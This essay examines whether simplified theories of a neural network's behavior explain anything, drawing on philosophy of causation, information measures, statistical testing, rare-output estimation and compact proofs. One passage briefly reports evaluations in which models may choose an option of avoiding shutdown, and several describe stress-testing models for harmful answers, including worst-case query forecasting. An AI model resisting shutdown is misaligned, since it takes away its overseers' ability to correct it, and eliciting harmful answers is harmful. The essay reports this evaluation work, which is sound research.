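Philosophers who study causation have tried to say what is wrong with an explanation that contains too much detail. In *Mental Causation* (1992), Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. The pigeon sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The scarlet color was enough to cause the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson, so "scarlet" is more specific than necessary. "Colored" is too broad, since the pigeon ignores blue. The triangle's redness is *proportional* to the pecking because "red" includes all the detail needed to explain the peck and no more.

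In 2010, James Woodward restated the idea in terms of what would happen if we intervened to change the cause. On his version, a good description of the cause conveys accurate information about the conditions under which the effect would have been different, and only that information. "Scarlet or not scarlet" is a poor description because it suggests that Sophie would not have responded to a crimson triangle. A complete list of shades, each with her response, is accurate but distinguishes between shades that make no difference to her.

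A network is more like the complete list than like "scarlet or not scarlet". This helps the redundancy argument, since someone with the complete list can see that all the reds lead to pecking. But nobody has one for a network. Researchers have to run the prompts and then decide which differences between them to ignore.

In the film-review example, the exact text of the twelve reviews corresponds to scarlet, and "twelve reviews labeled by length" corresponds to red. We could test whether the number of examples is a proportional cause by replacing the reviews with twelve others. If the probability of following the length rule stays near 88%, the number is at about the right level of detail. If the probability ranges from 40% to 99% depending on the wording, the number is too broad, like "colored", and the theory needs another variable.

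Laura Franklin-Hall objected in 2016 that Woodward's account doesn't favor high-level descriptions unless something restricts the choice of variables. For example, a variable with only two values, scarlet and sky blue, seems to pass the test because every change in its value changes what Sophie does, but it doesn't cover crimson.

The objection holds only if nobody specifies which alternatives the description must cover. A formal theory of a network's behavior therefore needs a specified set of prompts to which it applies.

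### Are more details better?

Carl Craver and David Kaplan make the best case against the idea that simplified models explain better. In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), they argue that, other things being equal, a model explains more when it includes more of the relevant details. An explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?", and a detail is relevant if it makes a difference to the answer. The complete explanation contains all the relevant details and only those, so they reject the view, which critics had attributed to them, that any added detail improves an explanation. Leaving out a relevant detail may make a model easier to teach or calculate with, but it doesn't make the explanation better.

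In an earlier article, from 2011, Kaplan and Craver applied a similar standard to a famous formula about finger movements. People who wag their two index fingers in alternation, and then speed up, switch involuntarily at some tempo to moving them in a mirror-image pattern. The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model describes this with an equation for φ, which measures how far the two fingers are out of step:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

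Alternation corresponds to φ = 180° and is stable only while b/a is greater than 1/4. The ratio falls as the tempo rises, so the equation predicts a sudden switch out of alternation. Kaplan and Craver accept that the equation describes the behavior well but deny that it explains the behavior, because its terms do not correspond to parts or activities of the nervous system.

The log-odds formula is in the same position. Its a and b don't correspond to components of the network, so Kaplan and Craver would presumably say it describes something that an account of the network's circuits should explain. This is a serious objection to calling the formula an explanation, but it supports premise 3 less than it seems to. The weights include every relevant detail, but someone still has to separate those details from a vast number of irrelevant ones, so by Craver and Kaplan's own standard the weights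 are not the complete explanation either.

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice defend a much more radical position in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). One of their examples is a simulation in which particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and collide by simple rules that conserve their number and momentum. Averaged over many particles, the simulated flow through a pipe is fastest in the middle and slows toward the walls in the same way as a real fluid's. Real water molecules do not hop between points on a grid. Batterman and Rice argue that the simulation still explains the flow of water because physicists can show mathematically that a large class of systems, including both the simulation and water, behaves alike on a large scale whatever the details. They deny that it explains the flow by sharing water's relevant features.

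Marc Lange replied in 2015 that this account is incomplete. If the simulation explains water's behavior because both belong to the same class, then water should equally explain the simulation's behavior, yet nobody would explain the simulation that way. He also argued that the account risks becoming the view it opposes. Both systems conserve momentum, for instance, and much of the explanation seems to rest on that shared feature.

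Lange's objections are convincing against the claim that shared features are unimportant, but they don't undermine the demand that a modeler give some reason why the omitted details don't matter. Philosophers also disagree about how false a model can be and still explain. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes the view that a model of natural selection can explain a trait while misdescribing migration, as long as migration made no difference. Wayne argues in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization* that idealizations can explain even when they misdescribe something that did make a difference.

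Physicists can derive that the molecular details of gases and fluids don't matter to their large-scale behavior. Evidence that a formula for a network's behavior can also leave out the network's details would have to come largely from experiments.

### Effective information

In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a way to measure whether a coarse description of a system captures its causes better than a detailed one. They imagine an experimenter who puts the system into each of its possible states equally often and looks at the next state. Their measure, *effective information*, is the number of bits that the next state carries about the state the experimenter chose. It equals the uncertainty about the next state before we know the choice, minus the average uncertainty that remains once we know it.

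Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C it moves to A, B or C with probability 1/3 each, and from D it stays at D. If the experimenter starts the system in each state a quarter of the time, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, which is an uncertainty of 2 bits. Once the starting state is known, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits if it was A, B or C, and zero if it was D. The average is 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

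If A, B and C are merged into a single state, the system has two states and always stays in the one it starts in. The uncertainty about the next state is 1 bit, and it disappears once we know which starting state was chosen, so the effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description scores higher than the detailed one, which Hoel and colleagues call *causal emergence*. If the measure is sound, a simplified model can be better than an exact one in a sense that doesn't depend on human limitations.

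However, the gain comes from how the experimenter chooses the states. Choosing equally between the two coarse states means choosing D half the time and A, B and C a sixth of the time each. With those frequencies, the detailed description also scores 1 bit. If we instead keep the original frequencies and merge the states, the coarse description scores 0.81 bits, the same as the detailed one. In general, merging states cannot increase the information if the frequencies stay fixed. Hoel accepted in 2017 that the choice of interventions changes with the level of description, and treated this as the source of the advantage.

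Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee (2022) object that the equal frequencies are not part of the system under study, and that an instruction to put the system into a merged state is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether to use A, B or C. Joe Dewhurst (2021) doubts that the measure shows causation at the higher level rather than a more informative description. Renzo Comolatti and Hoel (2022) responded to doubts about the measure by showing that about a dozen other measures of causation can also favor the coarse description. This makes the effect less likely to be a quirk of one formula, but it doesn't change the calculation for the four states.

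The gain can also occur in a deterministic system, such as a forward pass in a fixed numerical setup. Suppose A, B and C always lead to A, while D still leads to D. The starting state now fully determines the next one. If the four starting states are chosen equally often, the next state is A three quarters of the time, so the effective information is again 0.81 bits. Merging A, B and C raises it to 1 bit, as before. In a deterministic system, the gain arises only because several states lead to the same next state. If every state led to a different one, the detailed description would already have the highest possible effective information.

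For a language model, whether merging prompts gains anything depends on what we count as the effect. Two different prompts almost always give at least slightly different scores to the tokens in the vocabulary, so if the effect is the complete set of scores, merging gains little or nothing. If the effect is only whether "plus" or "minus" gets the higher score, many prompts have the same effect and merging can help. Suppose 10 out of 100 test prompts lead to "minus". Choosing each prompt equally often gives 0.47 bits, while merging the prompts into two groups by result and choosing each group equally often gives 1 bit. But we could get the same 1 bit without merging, by drawing half of our tests from the 10 prompts that lead to "minus".

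Weighting all possible prompts equally also suits text poorly, because nearly all strings of 100 tokens are gibberish and the measure would mostly describe how the model responds to them. A researcher could restrict the measure to sensible prompts, but would then have to decide which prompts are sensible. Someone also has to discover which prompts belong together before the measure can score the grouping, and this is the part a theory helps with.

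## Running a network and making general claims about it

People who doubt the value of theories of behavior often say that anyone who wants to know what a network does should run it. This is good advice for a single prompt, as with the film reviews.

Developers mostly want to know general things about a chatbot, such as whether any customer could get it to reveal someone else's address, or how often it will make up a refund policy after it launches in a new country. Running the network only shows them how it responds to particular inputs, so they need some other way to get from those responses to a general claim.

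### Classes of prompts

Hydari and Iqbal's count of 20-token continuations also applies to prompts, so there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of that length. A computer running a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10²⁶.

This number exaggerates the problem, because nearly all of these prompts are gibberish. But even if only ten of the 50,000 tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ prompts, which would take the same computer about 3,000 years, and 20 tokens is a short prompt. There are also too many of the invented film-review prompts to run. Someone with 1,000 labeled reviews can pick twelve of them, in order, in about 10³⁶ ways, and the formula's prediction of 88% is a claim about all of the resulting prompts.

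We can estimate an average without running the network on every prompt. If the model follows the length rule 88% of the time, a random sample of 1,000 prompts will usually give an estimate within about two percentage points of that, however many prompts there are. This is the best case for running the network instead of theorizing about it, but it works only if we can draw prompts at random from the class that matters and the behavior is common enough to appear in the sample.

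### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the model fails with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce about 30,000 failures, and the tests don't rule this out, though the true number may be zero.

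To bring the bound down to one expected failure in 100 million uses, the developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure, three times as many as there will be uses. Wu and Hilton point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) that we can learn almost nothing from n samples about probabilities far below 1/n. The number of failures observed will nearly always be zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

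The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble the prompts the model receives in use. Suppose the model fails only when a prompt mixes two particular languages, as one test prompt in a million does. After a launch in a new country, the share might be one in a thousand, which makes failures a thousand times more common. People who try to break a model change the mix of prompts on purpose. Passing every test puts no limit on the failure rate once the mix has changed.

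Even on a single prompt, a few runs can miss rare failures, because the decoder usually draws tokens at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models with public weights, without trying to get around their safety training. When the decoder always took the most likely token, a Llama model and a Qwen model each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the Llama model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and the Qwen model to 64%.

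These percentages depend heavily on the program that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would report at least one harmful answer for 63% of requests even if the model were perfectly safe. Its error rate can't have been that high for every model, since another model, Olmo, reached only 18%, but false alarms could still account for some of the increase.

### Forecasting the worst queries

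One way to make claims beyond the test sample is to extrapolate from it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's answer will show some unwanted behavior. A test that draws one answer per query records only whether the behavior occurred. The elicitation probability contains more information because it distinguishes a query with a one in 10,000 chance of producing the behavior from one with a one in a billion chance, even if neither produces it in the test.

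Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. It gives a rough idea of how bad the worst of n queries will be. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Each time n grows tenfold, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor. In the following invented example, a developer measures the first two rows and forecasts the rest:

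| Queries (n) | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Elicitation probability Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | about 6.5% |

The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. In this theory, the upper tails of a very wide range of distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which gives a straight line when they plot a suitable transformation of the probability against log n.

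They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

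For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed sentence per substance, because a single forward pass is enough to calculate it. A model can give the same information in other words, so in a smaller experiment they sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also generated system prompts for many different applications and forecast how likely the worst prompt was to make a model choose, for example, the option of avoiding shutdown in a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve.

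This forecasting formula fits the definition of a formal behavioral theory. It uses two parameters to predict what a network will do from the number of queries it receives. Jones and colleagues had full access to the models they studied, several of which their employer, Anthropic, had built. They ran the models to get the data, but they needed the formula to say anything about queries they hadn't run. There is also a mathematical reason to expect the line to be straight, beyond its fit to a few points.

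However, the formula doesn't explain why some queries work better than others. The method also requires the test queries to come from the same distribution as the real ones, and the researchers checked it only on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. A company that serves billions of queries would have to extrapolate much further.

### Drawing from a worse model

Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by drawing answers from the model takes tens of thousands of answers per query. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with *importance sampling*. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration by counting each harmful answer x as p(x)/q(x) of a failure, where p(x) is the probability that the original model gives that answer and q(x) is the probability that the altered copy does.

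For example, suppose there is only one harmful answer, with a probability of 20% in the altered copy and 0.01% in the original. In 1,000 draws from the altered copy, it will appear about 200 times. Each appearance counts as 0.0005, so the total is about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 draws gives the correct 0.01%. Drawing 1,000 answers from the original would most likely have produced no harmful answer.

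On their benchmarks, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. This made it practical to compare different wordings of the same request, and the chance of a harmful answer varied widely between them. One request had about a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from the Phi-4 model, while a paraphrase had a 19% chance. Another language model produced the paraphrases by simply rewording the requests, so users could easily use such wordings by accident.

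This is a serious problem for anyone who tests one wording and draws a conclusion about the request. A theory that treats paraphrases as equivalent would also be wrong by a factor of more than 100,000 in this case. Angell and colleagues avoid the problem by forecasting the worst case in a whole collection instead of the risk of each request. They estimated the risk for 30% of 7,725 paraphrases and used extreme value theory to predict the worst cases among the rest, with good results. But they split the collection at random, so the two parts contain different wordings of the same requests, and the second part is less new than the requests in a real deployment would be.

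### Estimating probabilities from the inside

Importance sampling still requires an example of the failure. If nobody can find a prompt that causes it, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton asked whether researchers could use the numbers the network computes internally to estimate the probability of an output they had never seen.

We might be able to estimate how likely a function is to produce a given output even when we can't find an input that produces it. For example, SHA-256 is a public formula that turns any file into a string of 256 bits. Anyone can run it, but nobody knows a feasible way to find a file that produces a given string. We can still easily estimate the probability that a random file will produce that string by treating the output as random, which gives 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

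The same file always gives the same string, so the output isn't random. Treating it as random is an idealization, like treating gas molecules as if they never collide. We can run the exact formula almost instantly, but a deliberately false assumption about it lets us answer a question that running it can't. The assumption is unusually safe here because cryptographers designed the formula to behave like a random one and have spent years looking for ways in which it doesn't, whereas nobody designs language models to fit a convenient assumption.

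Wu and Hilton tried the idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated random prompts of eight kinds, such as strings of Python code, and chose output tokens that ranked first on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 prompts. They ran more than 4 billion prompts of each kind to find the true probabilities. They limited the methods they were comparing to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the tokens even once.

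One of their methods works on the vector that the network computes just before it scores the tokens. They record this vector for n prompts and split each one into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. They then assume the parts are fully independent, so the first part from any prompt could have occurred with the second part from any other. Pairing every first part with every second part gives n² artificial vectors from n runs, or about 4 billion from 65,536. The estimate is the share of these vectors for which the chosen token scores highest.

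The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searched for prompts that produced the token. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the internal approach because that search is hopeless in cases like SHA-256.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison on the same networks and got a less clear result. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no prompt and returned zero. Wu and Hilton had handled such zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without the adjustment, the ranking depended on which errors the scoring penalized more. The recombination method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, so it came out ahead when the scoring heavily penalized underestimates.

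Parulekar and Liu also propose their own method, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in 100 million, for example, can be split into eight steps that each have a probability of one in ten. At each step they keep the internal vectors that come closest to producing the chosen token and generate variations on them. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did best on two of the networks and tied on the third. But they have to assume a distribution for the internal vectors to generate the variations, and they traced some of their worst underestimates to that assumption.

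So both internal methods rely on a small theory of the network's activations, and their errors arise largely where that theory is false. The weights determine the true probabilities exactly, but estimating them with these methods also required the theory.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues 2026) shows how to estimate a network's average output over all inputs without running the network. It describes the distribution of inputs by its averages, correlations and some higher-order statistics, then calculates how each layer changes them. The results for the final layer give the estimate.

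In a network with four hidden layers, each 256 units wide, this method was 10 to 100 times more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation. It did particularly well on rare events. With the computation needed to draw 5,695 samples, its error stayed below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than one in 5,695. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

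These networks are simpler than transformers, and their weights are random because they are untrained. The units of a random network are statistically interchangeable, like the molecules of a gas. After training, they no longer are, and Wu and colleagues say their accuracy guarantees don't carry over to trained networks. They suggest separating the structure that training adds to the weights from the remaining randomness, but they haven't worked out how.

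They also repeat a bold conjecture that analyzing a network's workings can always match sampling if the analyst knows how training selected the weights. If so, someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. The argument is that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking at random. This seems optimistic, because learning enough to choose well could take more work than playing the games.

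*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) also extends this kind of work from single tokens to whole texts, but it describes the field as "still in its infancy".

### Compact proofs

An estimate of a network's accuracy can be wrong, but for a small enough network it is possible to *prove* how often it gives the right answer. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports an experiment on how much it helps to understand the network before writing the proof. The experiment used a single-layer transformer trained to output the largest number in a list.

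If each list contains four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists. We can run the network on every one and count the correct answers, which proves how accurate it is without requiring us to understand how it works. But with eight numbers, there would be about 280 trillion lists.

Suppose someone discovers that the network works by giving larger numbers more attention and copying whichever number gets the most attention to the output. They can then check pairs of numbers instead of whole lists, confirming that the larger number in each pair gets more attention and measuring by how much. There are only 64², or 4,096, ordered pairs. They also have to check that copying a number raises its score enough to make it the highest. If the margins are large enough, the network is right on every list, including the ones nobody ran.

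Checking the parts separately saves work but weakens the guarantee. It doesn't show which deviations occur together, so one has to assume that the worst ones all coincide. On some lists the proof will then fail to guarantee a correct answer even though the network gives one. The result is a lower bound, such as "at least 90% of lists", when the true figure might be 99%. A better explanation of the network raises the bound or shortens the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a test of explanations as well as networks, and cites further work that uses it. A program takes the weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee will be weak or the calculation long.

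The main obstacle to applying this to larger networks is what *Compact Proofs* calls compounding structureless errors. Each part of a trained network roughly matches the explanation, but with a small deviation that has no pattern a proof could use. Suppose there are 200 deviations, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If they are independent, they will mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.14. A proof can't rely on this cancellation, so it has to allow for a total of 2. Large networks have many more parts and pass the errors through many layers, so the guarantee soon becomes worthless.

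*Compact Proofs* suggests settling for guarantees that hold in typical cases, which means assuming some independence. The method would then be close to Wu and Hilton's and would lose the certainty that made proofs attractive.

The experiment uses a toy model, and the proofs didn't teach the researchers anything fundamentally new about the network. But it shows that a theory and the weights can be used together. "It outputs the largest number" is a short theory of the network's behavior, and the proof uses the weights to establish how often the theory is true. Running the network on every list would also establish this, but that method takes the most computation.

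### Processes without shortcuts

All of these methods look for a shortcut, and there may not always be one. In his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to find out where they end up is to go through every step. His main examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is either black or white, and a fixed rule sets its next color from its current color and those of its two neighbors. One of the 256 such rules, Rule 110, can carry out any computation a computer can if it starts from a suitable row.

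A language model writing a long answer is also a step-by-step process, since each token depends on all the earlier ones. If that process is irreducible, no theory can give the thousandth token without the computation needed to produce the first 999. This favors running the model over using a theory to predict exactly what it will write. But it also means that someone who wants the exact text of the answers to 10²⁰ prompts has to run all of them.

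In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld asked whether cellular automata become more predictable when we ignore some of the detail. They grouped neighboring cells into blocks, gave each block a single color, and looked for a rule that correctly predicted the blocks' colors. They found such rules for many automata, including one that is irreducible at the level of its cells.

In the cellular automaton Rule 90, for example, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbors is black. After two steps, its color depends only on the cells two places to the left and right, because the effects of the cell between them cancel. Every second cell, at every second step, therefore also follows Rule 90, so we can predict those cells perfectly while ignoring the other half of the cells and steps.

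Rule 90 is an easy case because it has plenty of shortcuts. Rule 110 has exact shortcuts too, but some of them tell us very little about what it does. For instance, we can check by hand that no row can produce the pattern white, black, white, black, white at the next step. We can therefore predict, without any simulation, that this pattern will never appear after the starting row.

Irreducibility therefore doesn't rule out theories that, like the log-odds formula, ignore most of the detail. But the existence of coarse shortcuts doesn't show that any of them are useful.

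### Questions that are hard even with the weights

Complexity theory, the study of how much work it takes to solve problems, gives a more precise reason why full knowledge of a network may not be enough. If the inputs x and y are each either 0 or 1, a network can compute "not x" as 1 − x, and "x and y" as max(0, x + y − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. These operations are standard in neural networks, and any logical formula can be built from them. So for every logical formula there is a network of about the same size that outputs 1 when the formula is true.

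Now suppose we ask whether any combination of inputs makes the network output 1. This is the satisfiability problem. Nobody has found a method that solves it quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. With 300 binary inputs, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations to try. We may therefore be unable to find the answer, even though we know every weight and each run takes a tiny fraction of a second.

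Federico Adolfi and colleagues showed that finding the circuits that produce a network's behavior can also be computationally intractable. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defends explaining a model's behavior by its internal representations, but acknowledges this work as evidence of "in-principle limits" to such explanations.

These results count against the hope for a general procedure that turns any set of weights into the best short explanation. They count at least as much against the advice to run the network, because someone who can only run it has no better way to show that a bad output never occurs. They are also a problem for the redundancy argument, because some questions about a network are like the question of whether White can force a win at chess, where the rules determine the answer but working it out is impractical.

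But intractability concerns the hardest cases. A network built from a difficult logical formula is one of them, whereas a network trained on text may have regularities that make many questions about it much easier to answer. The transformer that picks the largest number has regularities that let us replace millions of runs with a few thousand checks. We can't tell from the complexity results alone whether a particular language model has similar regularities or is as hard to analyze as the network built from the formula.

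The difficulty also depends on how strong the claim is. For any network, however complicated, a few thousand random inputs will show whether it outputs 1 on about half of all inputs or on almost none. Distinguishing "almost none" from "none" is harder. A theory can help if it correctly describes the network's structure, but the evidence for the theory will come partly from tests that were too few to settle the question directly.

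## When a shorter description captures something real in the network

Someone could accept that theories of behavior are useful and still deny that they describe anything in the network. On this view, the log-odds formula for the film reviews helps people guess what the network will do, but nothing in the network corresponds to it. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether people's beliefs and desires are also just useful for prediction, and one proposal from that debate reduces the question to counting bits.

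### Dennett's real patterns

In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether beliefs are real, given that a complete physical description of a person would not mention them. His answer applies to any data, such as a picture made of dots. We can always record the picture by listing its dots one at a time. Dennett proposed that the picture contains a real pattern if some description of it is shorter than this list, whether or not anyone has found that description. The description can include exceptions. If the picture shows black and white bars with a few stray dots, "bars, except for these dots" is still shorter than the list. With enough stray dots, the description becomes as long as the list, and the picture no longer contains a real pattern.

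Dennett's main example was the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that John Conway invented in 1970. It is a good comparison because, like a network, it is completely specified. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are.

In Conway's Game of Life, five live cells in the right arrangement form a *glider*, which reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, a list of which cells are alive takes 10,000 bits. If the grid contains only a glider, about 17 bits are enough: just over 13 for its position, and 4 for its direction and the stage of its cycle. We can also predict that after 40 steps it will be ten cells further along, without updating any cells. The prediction fails if the glider runs into something, and then we have to apply Conway's rule step by step.

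The rule in Conway's Game of Life specifies only when cells turn on and off, and doesn't refer to gliders or movement. A defender of the redundancy argument would be right that gliders add no new facts to the rule and the starting grid. But whether a grid contains a glider doesn't depend on who is looking or how good they are at spotting one.

### Theory plus exceptions

In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen turned the same idea into a method for choosing between statistical models, known as minimum description length. The cost of describing data with the help of a theory has two parts:

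total length = L(theory) + L(data given the theory)

The first part is the number of bits needed to state the theory, and the second is the number needed to correct its mistakes.

Suppose a researcher asks a network 1,000 yes/no questions, records the more probable answer to each, and wants to send the answers to a colleague who already has the questions. A plain list takes 1,000 bits. Alternatively, the researcher could send a theory that takes 100 bits to state and is wrong on 20 of the questions. An efficient code spends log₂(1/p) bits on an event with probability p. With an error rate of 2%, that makes 5.64 bits for each exception and 0.029 bits for each answer that the theory gets right:

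20 × 5.64 + 980 × 0.029 ≈ 141 bits

The total is about 241 bits, less than a quarter of the list's length. The researcher could also send the network itself, but if it has 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, that takes 1.12 × 10¹¹ bits, about 100 million times the list's length.

How much detail a theory should have depends on how much data it has to cover. Suppose a more complicated theory takes 300 bits and is wrong only 0.5% of the time:

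| Description | Bits for 1,000 answers | Bits for 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| List of answers | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100-bit theory, wrong 2% of the time | 241 | 1,514 |
| 300-bit theory, wrong 0.5% of the time | 345 | 754 |
| The network's weights | 1.12 × 10¹¹ | 1.12 × 10¹¹ |

For 1,000 answers the extra accuracy isn't worth the extra 200 bits, but for 10,000 answers it is. The weights would beat the 100-bit theory only after about 800 billion answers. (They also determine the network's response to every other text, which the theory does not.)

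According to premise 3 of the redundancy argument, a theory is false wherever it disagrees with the network. By Dennett's standard, the 100-bit theory would still describe a real pattern in the 1,000 answers even if it got 300 of them wrong.

That standard is too easy to meet in some cases. If 980 of the 1,000 correct answers happen to be "yes", then "always yes" also has 20 exceptions, and it takes almost no bits to state. So a theory has to beat the best simple alternative as well as the plain list. A theory's length also depends on the language we state it in. At eight bits per character, 100 bits is only 12 characters, so a theory that short relies on vocabulary both researchers already share. Changing the language can add at most a fixed number of bits, however much data there is, but for 1,000 answers that number could be larger than the savings.

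### Weights that someone already has

The best reply on behalf of the redundancy argument is that the table counts the bits needed to describe the network, which both researchers may already have. If they do, one can tell the other to run it on the questions. That instruction takes only a few dozen bits, compared with 241, and leaves no exceptions.

The network's message is short but slow to decode, which a defender of the theory might raise as an objection. A network with 7 billion weights needs about 14 billion arithmetic operations per token, so 1,000 questions of 100 tokens take about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, compared with perhaps a few thousand for the theory. A single modern chip can do this in under a minute. The computer scientist Leonid Levin suggested combining message length and decoding time by adding the logarithm of the number of operations to the length of the message. That adds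 about 50 bits for the network and about 12 for the theory, and the network's total is still lower. Decoding time is a good reason to want a theory when there are too many prompts to run, but not when there are only 1,000 questions.

A better answer is that the theory may transfer to other networks. If the developers repeat the training with a new random seed, the weights they already have won't specify the new network. They could use the old network as a theory of the new one. If the two agree on 950 of the 1,000 answers, listing the exceptions will take 286 bits. If the 100-bit theory is again wrong on 20, listing its exceptions will take 141 bits, and the researchers have already stated the theory. The old network might instead need fewer bits, since a theory of one network may not fit the next. That depends on how much training runs have in common.

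The reply is also about a different question from Dennett's. He asked whether the data contain a pattern, and the reply is about whether a description is worth sending to someone, which depends on what they already have. Anyone who has the starting grid and Conway's rule can already work out every later state of the grid. If that were enough to make patterns unreal, gliders would be unreal too.

### Different mechanisms, same answers

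A short description of a network's answers can be accurate and still be wrong about how the network produces them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that compressing a file doesn't generally make its contents easier to understand. A description can also be understandable and fit several different mechanisms, as in a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees, who must judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one.

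If each object is either 0 or 1, three logic gates can solve the puzzle. Each gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The first gate compares objects one and two, the second compares objects three and four, and the third compares the results of the first two.

This circuit outputs 1 exactly when the number of ones among its four inputs is even. A device that counts the ones, gates that compare the first input with the third and the second with the fourth, or a table of all 16 answers could do the same. All four give the same output for every possible input, so nobody could distinguish them by their outputs. The short description "outputs 1 if the number of ones is even" is equally accurate for all of them.

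To tell them apart, we have to change something inside the device and observe the effect. A *causal abstraction* of a detailed model is a simpler causal model that correctly predicts the effects of such changes. For example, we could force the first gate in the circuit to output 1 whatever its inputs are. The circuit is a causal abstraction of a network only if a matching change to the network has the matching effect on the network's output.

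### A network with 13 variables

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output, which makes 13 variables. The first hidden layer calculates

max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄), max(0, x₄ − x₃)

At most one of the first two units is above zero, and together they add up to the difference between the first two inputs, d₁ = |x₁ − x₂|. The other two add up to d₂ = |x₃ − x₄|. The second hidden layer calculates

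max(0, d₁ − d₂), max(0, d₂ − d₁), d₁, d₂

The last layer multiplies these by the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, and replaces a negative total with zero:

y = max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

An output of zero means "yes" and anything above zero means "no". The last two weights have to be negative because, with +0.99, the output would be above zero whenever either pair differed, so the network would wrongly give "no" when both did. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) also subtracts these terms in its larger version of the example.

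The first gate of the circuit corresponds to the first two hidden units, and we count it as 1 when the two units are equal, which happens only when both are zero. The second gate corresponds in the same way to the other two units of that layer. No part of the circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the two calculations go as follows:

| Step | Circuit | Network |
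|---|---|---|
| First pair: 1, 0 | Gate 1 gives 0 (differ) | Units are 1 and 0 |
| Second pair: 1, 1 | Gate 2 gives 1 (match) | Units are 0 and 0 |
| Second hidden layer | No counterpart | Units are 1, 0, 1 and 0 |
| Output | Gate 3 gives 0: "no" | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01: "no" |

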